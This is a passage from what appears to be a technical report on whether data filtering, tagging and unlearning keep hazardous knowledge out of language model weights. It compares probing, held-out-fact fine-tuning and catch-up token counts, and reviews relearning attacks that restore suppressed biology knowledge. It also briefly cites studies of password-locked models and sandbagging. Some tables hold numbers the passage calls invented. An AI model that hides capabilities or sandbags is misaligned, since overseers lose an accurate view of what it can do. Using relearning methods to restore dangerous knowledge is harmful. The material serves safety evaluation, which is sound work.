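| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the real task. But the network with 1,000 hidden units did nearly as well on random labels, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorized a good deal. Training on fewer examples also made the part-of-speech probes more selective, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, generally didn't help.

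Fan and colleagues used three-layer networks to probe models pretrained with metadata. Probes of that size particularly need a control for memorization.

Random labels do a different job when the experimenter splits by drug. No probe can predict a random condition for a drug it has never seen, so accuracy should fall to the guessing rate. If it doesn't, the split has probably leaked, perhaps because the same drug appears under two names. This table shows plausible results for the example with 1,000 drugs, using invented numbers:

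| Split and labels | Unfiltered | Tagged | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sentence, true conditions | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| By sentence, random conditions | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| By drug, true conditions | 75% | 72% | 6% |
| By drug, random conditions | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The first row would suggest that filtering removed almost nothing. The second shows that the probe is memorizing the labels, and the third shows the difference between the models.

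Researchers disagree about how much to trust control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed random label creates an unnatural task that rewards pure memorization. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same label in the control task.

The probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.5% on a control task with random part-of-speech labels. This made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested it was the most selective. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to run further checks, but doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the information.

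### Probing tagged and filtered models

The most useful control for this comparison is a probe trained on the filtered model's activations. Each model needs its own probe, with the same design, drugs and split, because activations from different models aren't interchangeable. If the filtered model's probe scores above the guessing rate, the classifier may have missed some of the facts, or the drug names may contain clues. A probe on the absent drugs can help tell these explanations apart.

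Choosing the layer with the best score can also inflate results. With 200 test drugs and 5% accuracy from guessing, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the best of 32 independent layers would reach about 8% by chance. Neighboring layers have similar activations, which makes the inflation smaller, but the experimenter should still choose the layer on one set of drugs and report its accuracy on another.

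A tagged model needs to be probed both with and without the flagged tag, because the tag changes the activations that follow it and a fact might be readable only when the tag is present. Prompt length also affects probe results. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* reports that models trained with metadata do worse on short prompts, and linear probes for the hidden grammar showed the same weakness. With five tokens and no label, probes on the models trained with the most detailed labels scored around chance. At 50 to 100 tokens, they scored nearly as well as probes on the model trained without labels.

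Those probes identified the source of a text, so the result may not apply to facts. The experimenter should still also try a fact probe on longer prompts that don't state the answer.

*Inside-Out* (2025) sets a strict standard for what a probe adds to prompting. It defines hidden knowledge as present only when a score computed from a model's internal activations picks out correct answers better, by a clear margin, than any score based on its output probabilities. In the earlier quendrafil example, the tagged model already gets 80% of answers right under the flagged tag, so a fact probe that scores 72% reveals nothing that prompting missed. A probe could add more for the filtered model, which scores at the 5% guessing rate under every prompt. If a probe scored 15% on drugs it wasn't trained on, that would be the first sign that the filtered model had learned some of the flagged facts.

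## Fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others

Unlike probing, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can bring out knowledge that prompts miss, but it can also add new knowledge. Suppose a model can't say what quendrafil treats, but answers "gout" after fine-tuning on a few hundred questions about flagged drugs, including quendrafil. It may have recalled the fact or learned it from the training questions.

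Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a way to distinguish recall from new learning. The experimenter splits the flagged facts into two sets, fine-tunes the model on one, and tests it on the other. If the facts in the second set can't be inferred from those in the first, a model that answers questions about them well above chance must have stored them before fine-tuning.

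### Why training on one fact can bring back another

The mixture equation gives a possible reason why this should work on a tagged model. Given a plain medical question, the model assigns the flagged condition a low probability, so its answer is mostly a guess. Each fine-tuning example pairs a plain question with a correct flagged answer. The model can fit many of these examples at once by raising that probability for all plain medical questions, which also improves its answers about drugs that the examples never mention.

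A filtered model can't do this because it has no flagged knowledge to draw on. It has to store each training fact separately, and learning that quendrafil treats gout doesn't help it answer questions about other drugs.

No published study appears to have taken a model pretrained with tags, fine-tuned it on some facts and tested it on others. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) provides the nearest evidence. Models trained to show a skill only after a password often showed it without the password after fine-tuning on a few demonstrations, though recovering multiple-choice knowledge took a few hundred.

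### Setting up the test

The two sets of facts have to be independent. Deeb and Roger's standard is that someone who knew all the facts but one still couldn't realistically guess the last. Planted facts can meet this standard if the experimenter draws each drug's condition at random and splits the facts by drug. Facts about real subjects are harder to split this way. Deeb and Roger had to remove some WMDP questions because several relied on the same piece of information and others tested skills instead of facts.

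Every model gets the same number of examples in the same format, with no tag in the prompt. The experimenter should try the same range of learning rates on each model, since a rate that works well for one model may barely change another. Deeb and Roger tried six rates, each double the one before, and made six passes over the training facts at each rate.

Choosing the learning rate and stopping point requires a third set of flagged facts, used for nothing else. Deeb and Roger chose both using the same held-out facts they tested on, which inflates the scores. With 36 combinations of learning rate and stopping point to choose from, even a model that only guesses can score several points above chance on its best combination.

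As a control, the filtered model goes through the same fine-tuning. If the filter worked, any improvement in its performance on the held-out facts can't come from recall. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that fine-tuning can improve even a model that hides nothing, so the control is necessary.

### Results on unlearned models

Deeb and Roger built the test to check unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, a method that trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, and a method that trains it on wrong answers. They used four sets of questions:

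- the years of major events in the 20th century
- the MMLU exam, grouped into broad subjects with little information in common
- the reduced WMDP set
- the birth years of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning

For each set, they retrained the unlearned model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They summarized the results as

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

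For the three sets of facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method, at settings that left the model's other knowledge mostly intact. Unlearning had therefore hidden most of these facts without removing them.

The recovery rate includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 64% on four-option questions, a model guessing at random would score 25%, a recovery rate of 39%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 56%. A model with that accuracy would keep 80% of the original margin over chance, and so most of the knowledge.

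With the invented birth years, by contrast, recovery was below 35% after two of the three methods, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, though it was high after RMU. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. Choosing the best of many runs could explain most of that model's margin over 25%, so the birth years used for retraining and those used for testing seem to share little information.

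In another experiment, Deeb and Roger kept the birth years in the model by teaching them to the first half of the network's layers, freezing those layers, and applying unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned facts fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore recover birth years when they are present, which makes it more likely that the two methods with low recovery had removed them.

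They suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored more superficially than facts learned in pretraining. Someone comparing tagging and filtering should therefore include the invented drugs in the pretraining data. Adding them later by fine-tuning would take much less compute but might give a misleading result.

### Later tests of the same kind

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained unlearned models on 10% or 30% of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten and tested them on the rest. Accuracy on the full set was 0% before retraining. After retraining on only 10% of the facts, accuracy on the rest rose above 60% in the strongest case. In most of the models, retraining on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the forgotten facts also brought back some of those facts.

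In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) retrained on 80% of the facts and tested on the other 20%. The table shows their results for WMDP-Bio questions on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 64.0% before unlearning.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Held-out facts after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% |
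| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% |

MLP Breaking disrupts the parts of the network thought to store facts. CIR and MCU are additions that steer the changes away from the directions in which the model's activations vary most.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the high scores in the first two rows to these main directions, which many facts share. Ordinary unlearning mostly shifts activations along these directions. Retraining on some of the facts reverses the shift, often by more than 90%, and so restores the other facts too.

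### How tagging differs from unlearning

After tagging or unlearning, a model can fail questions about facts it still stores. One general change may hide many of these facts, so fine-tuning on some of them can make the rest accessible again. Knowledge the model lacks takes much more fine-tuning to restore. In Shilov, Cloud and colleagues' *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an unlearned model needed 13 million tokens of fine-tuning to return to its baseline on biology text, while filtered models needed 85 to 92 million.

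An unlearned model once gave the answers without any tag, so fine-tuning may simply restore that behavior. A model pretrained with tags, however, has seen flagged facts almost only beside the tag, so fine-tuning has to link plain questions to those facts, which may take more examples. Lee and colleagues' models fall in between, because they learned most of their biology before the token existed.

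Unlearning is meant to damage the stored knowledge, while tagging trains the model to predict flagged text well. Fine-tuning could therefore recover more of that knowledge from a tagged model than from an unlearned one, so published recovery rates for unlearning are only a rough guide to recovery in tagged models.

With a tagged model, the experimenter can supply the tag to see how much the model knows before any fine-tuning. An unlearned model has no equivalent of the tag, so Deeb and Roger had to use the original model for comparison. The corresponding comparison here is the unfiltered model.

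### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter takes 500 planted drugs from the flagged group and uses 200 for training, 100 for choosing the settings and 200 for the final test. Each drug treats one of 20 equally common conditions, so guessing gives about 10 correct answers on the final test. None of the models refuses, and no prompt contains a tag. The table shows invented but plausible results.

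| Model | Training facts, before | Training facts, after | Held-out facts, before | Held-out facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 160 | 198 | 160 | 164 |
| Tagged | 13 | 198 | 13 | 140 |
| Filtered | 10 | 194 | 10 | 11 |

After fine-tuning, all three models score nearly perfectly on the training facts, so those scores hardly distinguish them. An experimenter who tested only on those facts would conclude that the filtered model had known them before fine-tuning.

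On the held-out facts, the tagged model gains 127 correct answers and the filtered model gains one. The fine-tuning data contained none of these answers, so the tagged model must have learned them earlier. After fine-tuning, it scores 65 percentage points above the guessing rate, which is about 84% of the unfiltered model's 77-point margin.

Other results on the held-out facts would lead to different conclusions. In each row below, both models have learned nearly all the training facts.

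| Explanation | Tagged, before and after | Filtered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 13, then 140 | 10, then 11 |
| New learning only | 13, then 14 | 10, then 11 |
| Overlap between the sets | 13, then 52 | 10, then 50 |
| Recall and overlap | 13, then 150 | 10, then 50 |

In the second row, both models memorized the training facts and learned nothing else. In the third row, some of the held-out facts could be inferred from the training facts. For example, drugs with similar names might treat the same condition, and both models could learn this pattern.

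In the last row, the experimenter can treat the filtered model's final score as a new guessing rate. If the tagged model's final score is s and the filtered model's is f, the share of held-out facts that the tagged model recalled is roughly

(s − f) / (1 − f) = (0.75 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.67

This assumes that the overlap is as likely to give away facts the tagged model can recall as facts it can't.

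### When the filtered model also improves

The facts used for fine-tuning and testing can overlap even when they look unrelated. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 fictional authors. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before these authors were invented. After fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, the model did significantly better on the rest.

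Feng and colleagues attribute this to hidden patterns in the questions. There are ten questions per author, so if the split was by question, some authors may also have appeared in both the fine-tuning and test sets.

A filtered model can score higher on a test without learning any true facts. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models on biology documents that a language model had rewritten to be false, and the models' scores on hazardous-biology questions often rose. The researchers suspect that biology-themed text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test.

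The filtered model may also improve because the classifier missed some flagged documents, in which case part of the improvement is real recall. A similar improvement on the absent drugs would instead suggest overlap or a shortcut, as with solved examples.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model how to answer a type of question. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) first trained models to answer questions about capitals or currencies, with wrong answers about capitals in one version. It then trained them on plain statements about new capitals. Both kinds of question training substantially improved the models' answers about the new capitals, even though those facts had never appeared in question form.

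This kind of improvement is still recall, since the answers come from the model's weights, but it has nothing to do with the tag. To separate the two effects, the experimenter can first train every model on questions about acceptable drugs and retest it on flagged drugs. Any further improvement after training on flagged drugs is then more likely to come from overcoming the tag's effect.

Fine-tuning could instead make the filter look better than it was. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that training a model on facts it doesn't know can make it forget facts it does. All 200 training facts are new to a filtered model but mostly familiar to a tagged one, so fine-tuning could erase some of the facts that the filtered model had learned from documents the filter missed. If the filtered model's score on acceptable drugs also drops, fine-tuning probably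 caused this kind of forgetting.

### How quickly a model learns the training facts

The training facts can provide some evidence too, because models tend to relearn a fact faster than they learn a new one. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained models to match medical terms with their identifiers. By the tenth pass over the data, the models had stopped improving on terms for which they already had latent knowledge, but they were still learning other terms up to the twentieth.

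Terms that a model partly knows may also be easier to learn for other reasons. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) controlled for this with 576 invented facts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Some versions of the model learned a fact, while others saw the same names and answers without the link between them. All the versions then trained on about 3,000 other facts, which made them partly forget the first ones.

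The versions that had once learned a fact relearned it in about 18% fewer updates. Versions that had learned a wrong answer to the same question had no such advantage, so practice with the question alone doesn't explain the result.

An 18% reduction is small compared with the difference between 140 and 11 correct answers in the worked example. Zhou also studied partly forgotten facts, and a model may recover facts hidden behind a tag faster than those. Learning speed is a useful second measure, but the held-out score is easier to interpret.

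### What a failed test shows

A model that fails on the held-out facts may still store them. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

This kind of test can also miss facts that nobody has tried to hide. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise fine-tuned models on some facts and tested them on others. Their test missed most facts about people who had only one biography in the training data, even though the models had memorized those facts.

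Xiao and colleagues' analysis suggests another way for the test to fail. In their simplified model, the share of a change that retraining reverses along one direction of the activations is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is how much the activations vary in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many steps for the same recovery. Their best method concentrates its changes in such directions, so its score of 26.4% could mean that the facts are gone or that the retraining was too short to restore them.

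The answer format can also hide knowledge. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models and tested them on WMDP-Bio. The models tended to return to their original accuracy when scored by the probabilities of the answer letters, but recovered less when scored by the probabilities of the answer texts, particularly for one of the unlearning methods.

The held-out score is a lower bound on what a model knows, after allowing for guessing and for overlap between the fine-tuning and test facts. A tagged model that scores 70% must store many of the facts, and a better procedure might recover more. A model with a low score may also know more than this procedure could recover.

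A lower bound is still useful for comparing tagging and filtering. If the tagged model's bound is high, the developer knows that the tag didn't keep the facts out of the weights, even if it's uncertain exactly how much the model knows. With planted facts, the experimenter also knows that the filtered model never read about the held-out drugs, so they don't have to rely on its low score to conclude that the facts are absent.

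For real flagged text, the filtered model's low score matters more, because the classifier may have missed some documents. The tagged model can be used to check how sensitive the test is. If it scores 80% with the flagged tag and 70% after fine-tuning, fine-tuning recovers 65 of the 75 points above the 5% expected from guessing. The filtered model's 11 correct answers out of 200 are then fairly good evidence that it has little knowledge of the same kind. Allowing for sampling error, the same fine-tuning could recover at most about 5% of the facts from the filtered model.

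Facts from documents that the filter missed may be harder to recover than facts that the tagged model read many times. A filtered model may have seen such a fact only once or twice, in a single wording, like the facts that Allen-Zhu and Li's test failed to detect.

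## Counting the fine-tuning a filtered model needs to catch up

Anyone who has a filtered model's weights can train the model on the kind of text the developer removed. If the filter worked, the model has to learn the material from the beginning, which should take more text than recovering something it already knows. The catch-up count is the number of fine-tuning tokens a model needs to match the unfiltered model on flagged content.

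Measuring how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to catch up requires fine-tuning text that covers the tested facts. The held-out-facts test leaves those facts out of the text, so a filtered model should never catch up on that test, however long it trains.

### Reading the cost off a learning curve

The experimenter first sets a target by scoring the unfiltered model on flagged content without fine-tuning it. They then fine-tune the filtered model on text from the flagged domain, test it at intervals and plot its score against the number of fine-tuning tokens. The number of tokens at which the curve reaches the target is the amount of fine-tuning the filtered model needs to catch up.

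The crossing usually falls between two tests. If the model scores s₁ after T₁ tokens and s₂ after T₂ tokens, and the target s lies between them, a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives

log T = log T₁ + (log T₂ − log T₁) × (s − s₁) / (s₂ − s₁)

For example, suppose the target is 80% and a filtered model scores 45% after 10 million tokens and 84% after 100 million. Interpolating on a logarithmic token scale puts the crossing 35/39 of the way between those two token counts, at about 79 million tokens. If the model never reaches the target, the experimenter can report only that it needs more tokens than the largest number tried.

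The learning rate affects the result here too. Rathi and Radford searched over learning rates and used the one that brought each model to the target in the fewest steps. Glarou and Jaggi did the same.

A flat curve makes the crossing hard to locate. Suppose a model gains 2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens, and its score has a standard error of 1.7 points, which is about right for the 868 robust WMDP-Bio questions. An error of that size moves the crossing by 0.85 of a tenfold step, so the number of tokens needed could easily be seven times the estimate or one seventh of it.

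Dividing the number of fine-tuning tokens by the number of pretraining tokens makes models of different sizes easier to compare. When fine-tuning updates all the weights, each token takes about as much compute as it did in pretraining, so the ratio is also roughly the fraction of pretraining compute needed to catch up.

### The curve to expect from a tagged model

A tagged model that retained the flagged knowledge should improve steeply early in fine-tuning. This prediction is based on the training objective and related experiments, and the numbers below are invented to illustrate it. They are accuracies on untagged questions about planted drugs, after fine-tuning on passages about those drugs. The unfiltered model starts at 80%.

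| Fine-tuning tokens | Tagged model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5% | 5% |
| 0.1 million | 55% | 6% |
| 1 million | 74% | 15% |
| 10 million | 82% | 45% |
| 100 million | 90% | 84% |

The tagged model reaches 80% after about 5.6 million fine-tuning tokens, while the filtered model needs 79 million, about 14 times as many. The ratio is larger at 40%. The tagged model had already passed that level at its first test, after 0.1 million tokens, while the filtered model needs about 6.8 million, at least 68 times as many.

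The lower part of the curve is better evidence of latent knowledge, because the last few points may depend on facts the tagged model never learned well and has to learn now. An experimenter should therefore report how much fine-tuning the model needs to get halfway to the target, as well as how much it needs to reach it. With the flagged tag in the prompt, this tagged model would already score 80%, so it would need no fine-tuning to catch up.

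The prediction changes if the experimenter measures loss on medical text instead of accuracy on questions. In the earlier quendrafil example, the model assigns the flagged condition a probability of 0.02 without a tag. Under the mixture equation, the untagged probability of a whole medical passage is then at least 0.02 times its probability under the flagged tag. Removing the tag therefore raises the total loss on the passage by at most −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Over 2,048 tokens, that is at most about 0.002 per token.

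If the model follows the equation, it identifies the kind of text after a few sentences and predicts the rest almost as well as an unfiltered model. It would then be close to the target before any fine-tuning. A real tagged model may do worse, since it was trained on little or no medical text without a tag.

### Filtered models after 305 million tokens of biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest of these fine-tuning tests, on the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*, which had trained on 550 billion tokens.

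The strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This was 9.36% of documents in the final stage of training, slightly more than in the main stage. The weak filter differed only in the final stage, where a classifier reviewed the documents that the word list had caught, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

Before fine-tuning, both filtered models scored 8 to 12 points below the unfiltered one on the robust subset and the cloze version of WMDP-Bio.

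The researchers then fine-tuned each model for two passes over 24,453 biology papers that accompany WMDP, a total of 305 million tokens in up to 10,000 steps. The benchmark's questions come from the same collection, so the papers should cover much of the material being tested. They did this four times for each model, twice updating all the weights and twice training only small added components, and averaged the results.

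The scores after fine-tuning appear only in a plot. According to O'Brien and colleagues, all the models improved, but the filtered ones were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered baseline at the end. If that baseline is the unfiltered model's starting score, catching up takes more than 305 million tokens, or 0.055% of pretraining. Averaging four runs may make the filtered models look somewhat harder to retrain than they are, because anyone trying to restore the knowledge would keep the best run.

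This much fine-tuning is a modest obstacle in absolute terms. Each run took about 34 processor-hours (17 hours on two processors), compared with about 15,600 for pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing power. They note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and those are only a harmless proxy for dangerous material.

### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

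The same study compared filtering with circuit breaking, which changes a model after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains small components added to the model so that text on an unwanted subject produces activations unrelated to the original ones, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before. The researchers also tried adding adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted behavior and then trains the model against it.

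Before fine-tuning, circuit breaking looked about as good as filtering, slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the cloze version. A little fine-tuning on the biology papers then brought the circuit-broken model back to the baseline, while the filtered models improved slowly. O'Brien and colleagues put the difference at more than a factor of ten.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using the same settings. Circuit breaking quickly failed here too, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. WikiText is a useful control because they chose it to be unrelated to biology threats, so a large rise on WMDP-Bio suggests that the model already had the knowledge.

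The control may not work for a tagged model. Untagged encyclopedia text looks like ordinary unflagged text, so training on it doesn't push the model to raise the probability of the flagged condition. A tagged model could store all the flagged facts and still show no improvement after this kind of fine-tuning.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model may have made it slightly harder to retrain. But none of the models stayed resistant when the researchers fine-tuned them on the biology papers and then put the source passage in the prompt.

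### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford report a much larger number for filtering, but it applies to models before any fine-tuning. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and measured their loss on medical text. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

An unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the compute to match the largest model trained with medical tokens removed, and about 1/30 to match the one trained with document filtering. Both gaps widen with model size, so filtering holds large models back more than small ones, relative to their unfiltered counterparts.

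These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size, and a factor of 7,000 in compute is a factor of about 84 in size. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters would. With document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million parameters.

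The smaller figure is less certain. By the same estimate, the smallest unfiltered model in the series used about 1/890 of the largest one's compute, so the 7,000-fold result probably depends on extending a fitted line beyond the models they trained.

Document filtering was weaker because medical text is spread thinly over many documents. About 77% of the documents contained some medical tokens, but the document classifier flagged only 18% as medical, so most documents with some medical text stayed in the training data. Only about half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so the filter also removed a good deal of harmless text. At 521 million parameters, token filtering could reach the same medical loss as document filtering with less damage to biology performance.

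Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford masked medical tokens only after the first 40% of training, the slowdown was about ten times smaller.

### Fine-tuning filtered and unlearned models on medical text

In a separate test, Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to catch up. They fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until its loss on other medical text matched the unfiltered model's. For comparison, they used RMU, the unlearning method from the earlier held-out-facts tests.

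At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took about 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking about 3 times as many, and token removal about 13 times as many. The absolute numbers appear only in a plot, so they can't be converted into shares of pretraining here. As models grew, every method took a smaller share of pretraining to undo, and the share fell fastest for RMU.

The slowdown poorly predicts how many fine-tuning tokens it takes to undo filtering. It is more than 200 times larger for token removal than for document filtering, but undoing token removal took only about 9 times as many tokens.

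The starting loss can be even more misleading. The RMU model began with a loss of 10.73, about three times that of the token-removal model. Guessing uniformly among its roughly 100,000 possible tokens would have given a loss of 11.5, only slightly worse. Yet the RMU model's loss dropped steeply within a few steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. RMU had apparently disrupted the model's use of its medical knowledge without removing much of it.

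### Adding suppression to filtering

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi ask whether a developer can use the removed text to make a filtered model harder to retrain. They first removed the documents ranked as most medical, up to 20% of all tokens. This cutoff caught 99% of medical documents in a test set but also flagged many non-medical ones.

They then trained on the remaining text as usual, but after every 50 steps they took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical documents, which changes the weights to make that text less likely. The ordinary steps in between help preserve the model's general ability. The extra steps add about 2% to the compute used for pretraining.

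The table shows results for models with 1.03 billion parameters, each trained on 20.6 billion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. The catch-up figure is the number of PubMed tokens a model needs to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed text.

| Method | Catch-up cost | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
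| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 0.0011% |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the document-filtered model caught up in two or three steps. With suppression, it needed about 51.

RMU is harder to undo than document filtering in this table but was easier to undo in Rathi and Radford's experiment. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to an already filtered model, so their RMU model had far less medical knowledge to recover. Rathi and Radford appear to have applied it to an unfiltered one.

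Suppression had to happen during pretraining to make catching up much harder. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to a finished 521-million-parameter model, using the same documents, the model needed at most 1.06 times as much fine-tuning to catch up as it did with filtering alone. When they spread the same procedure over pretraining, it needed 13.5 times as much.

Unlike filtering, suppression worked slightly better when it began late. Starting it after 60% of pretraining raised the required fine-tuning to 16 times the amount needed after filtering at this model size, but hurt the model more on biology. The filter was in place from the beginning whether suppression started early or late, so the late start didn't give the model a chance to learn medicine first.

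These experiments also show that a model with a higher starting loss doesn't always need more fine-tuning to catch up. An optimizer keeps running averages of past updates, and suppression can either share these averages with ordinary training or keep its own. In a 224-million-parameter model, sharing them raised the initial PubMed loss by 25.2, compared with 8.1 for separate averages. But the model with shared averages needed only 2.5 times as much fine-tuning as a filtered model, while the one with separate averages needed 3.4 times as much. Sharing also raised the loss on biology text by 54.1, compared with 2.0 for separate averages.

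Glarou and Jaggi emphasize that suppression becomes more effective with scale. Undoing it took 3 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as many at 1.03 billion. As a share of pretraining, however, the fine-tuning needed to undo suppression fell from 0.017% for the smallest model to 0.010% for the largest. The ratio rose partly because filtering alone took slightly fewer tokens to undo in larger models. The largest model also had a weaker suppression setting, which may have lowered its share. Only four sizes were tested, each pretrained once, so the trend beyond a billion parameters is uncertain.

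### Why the filtering results seem to conflict

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models hadn't caught up after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, while Glarou and Jaggi's caught up after 0.10 million. O'Brien and colleagues' models would therefore need at least 3,000 times as many tokens, or about 110 times as large a share of pretraining.

The results probably differ largely because the studies measured different things. The loss on a medical paper is an average over all its tokens, most of which are ordinary words, grammar and familiar scientific phrasing. Before fine-tuning, the document-filtered model's PubMed loss was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's. This means it gave each correct token a probability about 19% lower on average, so it had only a small gap to close.

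The unfiltered model was also easy to match, because it had trained on educational web pages and nobody had adapted it to PubMed. A few steps of fine-tuning can teach the filtered model how these papers are laid out, which abbreviations they use and which words tend to appear together. These gains in style can make up for missing facts in the average, even if the model has learned hardly any of those facts.

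Glarou and Jaggi's own results support this. They stopped fine-tuning their smaller models as soon as their PubMed loss matched the unfiltered model's, then measured the loss on the correct answers to medical questions. The table gives the results for the 521-million-parameter models as differences from the unfiltered model.

| Method | Medical-question loss before fine-tuning | Medical-question loss when PubMed loss matches |
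|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The document-filtered model had caught up on medical text but had made no progress on medical questions. Its loss on those questions was 1.54 higher than the unfiltered model's, which means it typically gave each token of a correct answer about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model did. Fine-tuning on papers can't explain most of this gap by having made the model worse at questions in general, because its loss on nonmedical questions rose by only 0.09.

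Suppression clearly delays the recovery of text loss, but its advantage over token filtering in keeping out facts is less certain. The suppressed model needed 1.58 million tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model's PubMed loss, while the token-filtered model needed 0.18 million, but at those points both were equally far behind the unfiltered model on medical questions. In longer fine-tuning runs, up to 0.08% of pretraining, the two also ended up with similar losses on medical questions, at both 521 million and 1.03 billion parameters.

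The studies differ in other ways that could matter:

- **Domain:** O'Brien and colleagues tested specialized biology, while the other two studies tested medicine as a whole. General medical vocabulary may be easier to pick up than the details of particular experiments.
- **Filter:** Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of all tokens, more than twice the share of documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed. This should have made their model harder to retrain, so it doesn't help explain the low cost.
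- **Scale:** The 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on about 27 times as much text as the 1.03-billion-parameter ones. The unfiltered model had more opportunity to learn rare facts, which would make its score harder to match.
- **Fine-tuning settings:** O'Brien and colleagues report results for one learning rate, while Glarou and Jaggi used the fastest of several for each model.

The choice between measuring text loss and asking questions doesn't fully explain why studies differ in how much fine-tuning filtered models need to catch up. Shilov and colleagues also measured loss on text, yet their filtered models needed at least 85 million tokens. It isn't clear how much of the remaining difference comes from the domain, the models or the format of the fine-tuning text.

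Text loss is a risky measure for comparing tagged and filtered models. A tagged model might start almost at the target loss because it has already learned the facts, and a filtered model might reach that loss in three fine-tuning steps without learning them. An experimenter who saw only the step counts could wrongly conclude that filtering had removed almost nothing.

Asking questions about planted facts throughout fine-tuning would distinguish the two cases. The experimenter can also remove much of the effect of style by first fine-tuning every model, including the unfiltered one, on harmless papers in the same format. The unfiltered model's score after this step is the target, and the experimenter starts counting flagged-domain tokens only once this step is finished.

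## Whether the answer differs for facts and for tendencies

Filtering made biology facts slow to restore in O'Brien and colleagues' models. But in Maini and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on only the safest text complied with harmful requests slightly more often than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the results differ because the filters had different targets.

A scientific fact is precise, and a model can learn it only from the few documents that contain it. A tendency, which the researchers call a propensity, is a way of responding that requires no precise knowledge, such as writing toxic text, trying to comply with harmful requests or following a set of principles. They hypothesize that filtering can durably keep a model from learning facts but not from acquiring tendencies. If so, the idea that a model must understand bad behavior to resist it may hold for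 tendencies but not for facts.

### Why tendencies are harder to filter out

Many more documents show a tendency than state any single fact. A filter that catches 98% of flagged text, and whose misses are independent, has an 82% chance of catching all ten documents about an obscure drug. If 1% of a 500-billion-token corpus shows people helping with reckless requests, the same filter leaves 100 million tokens of it.

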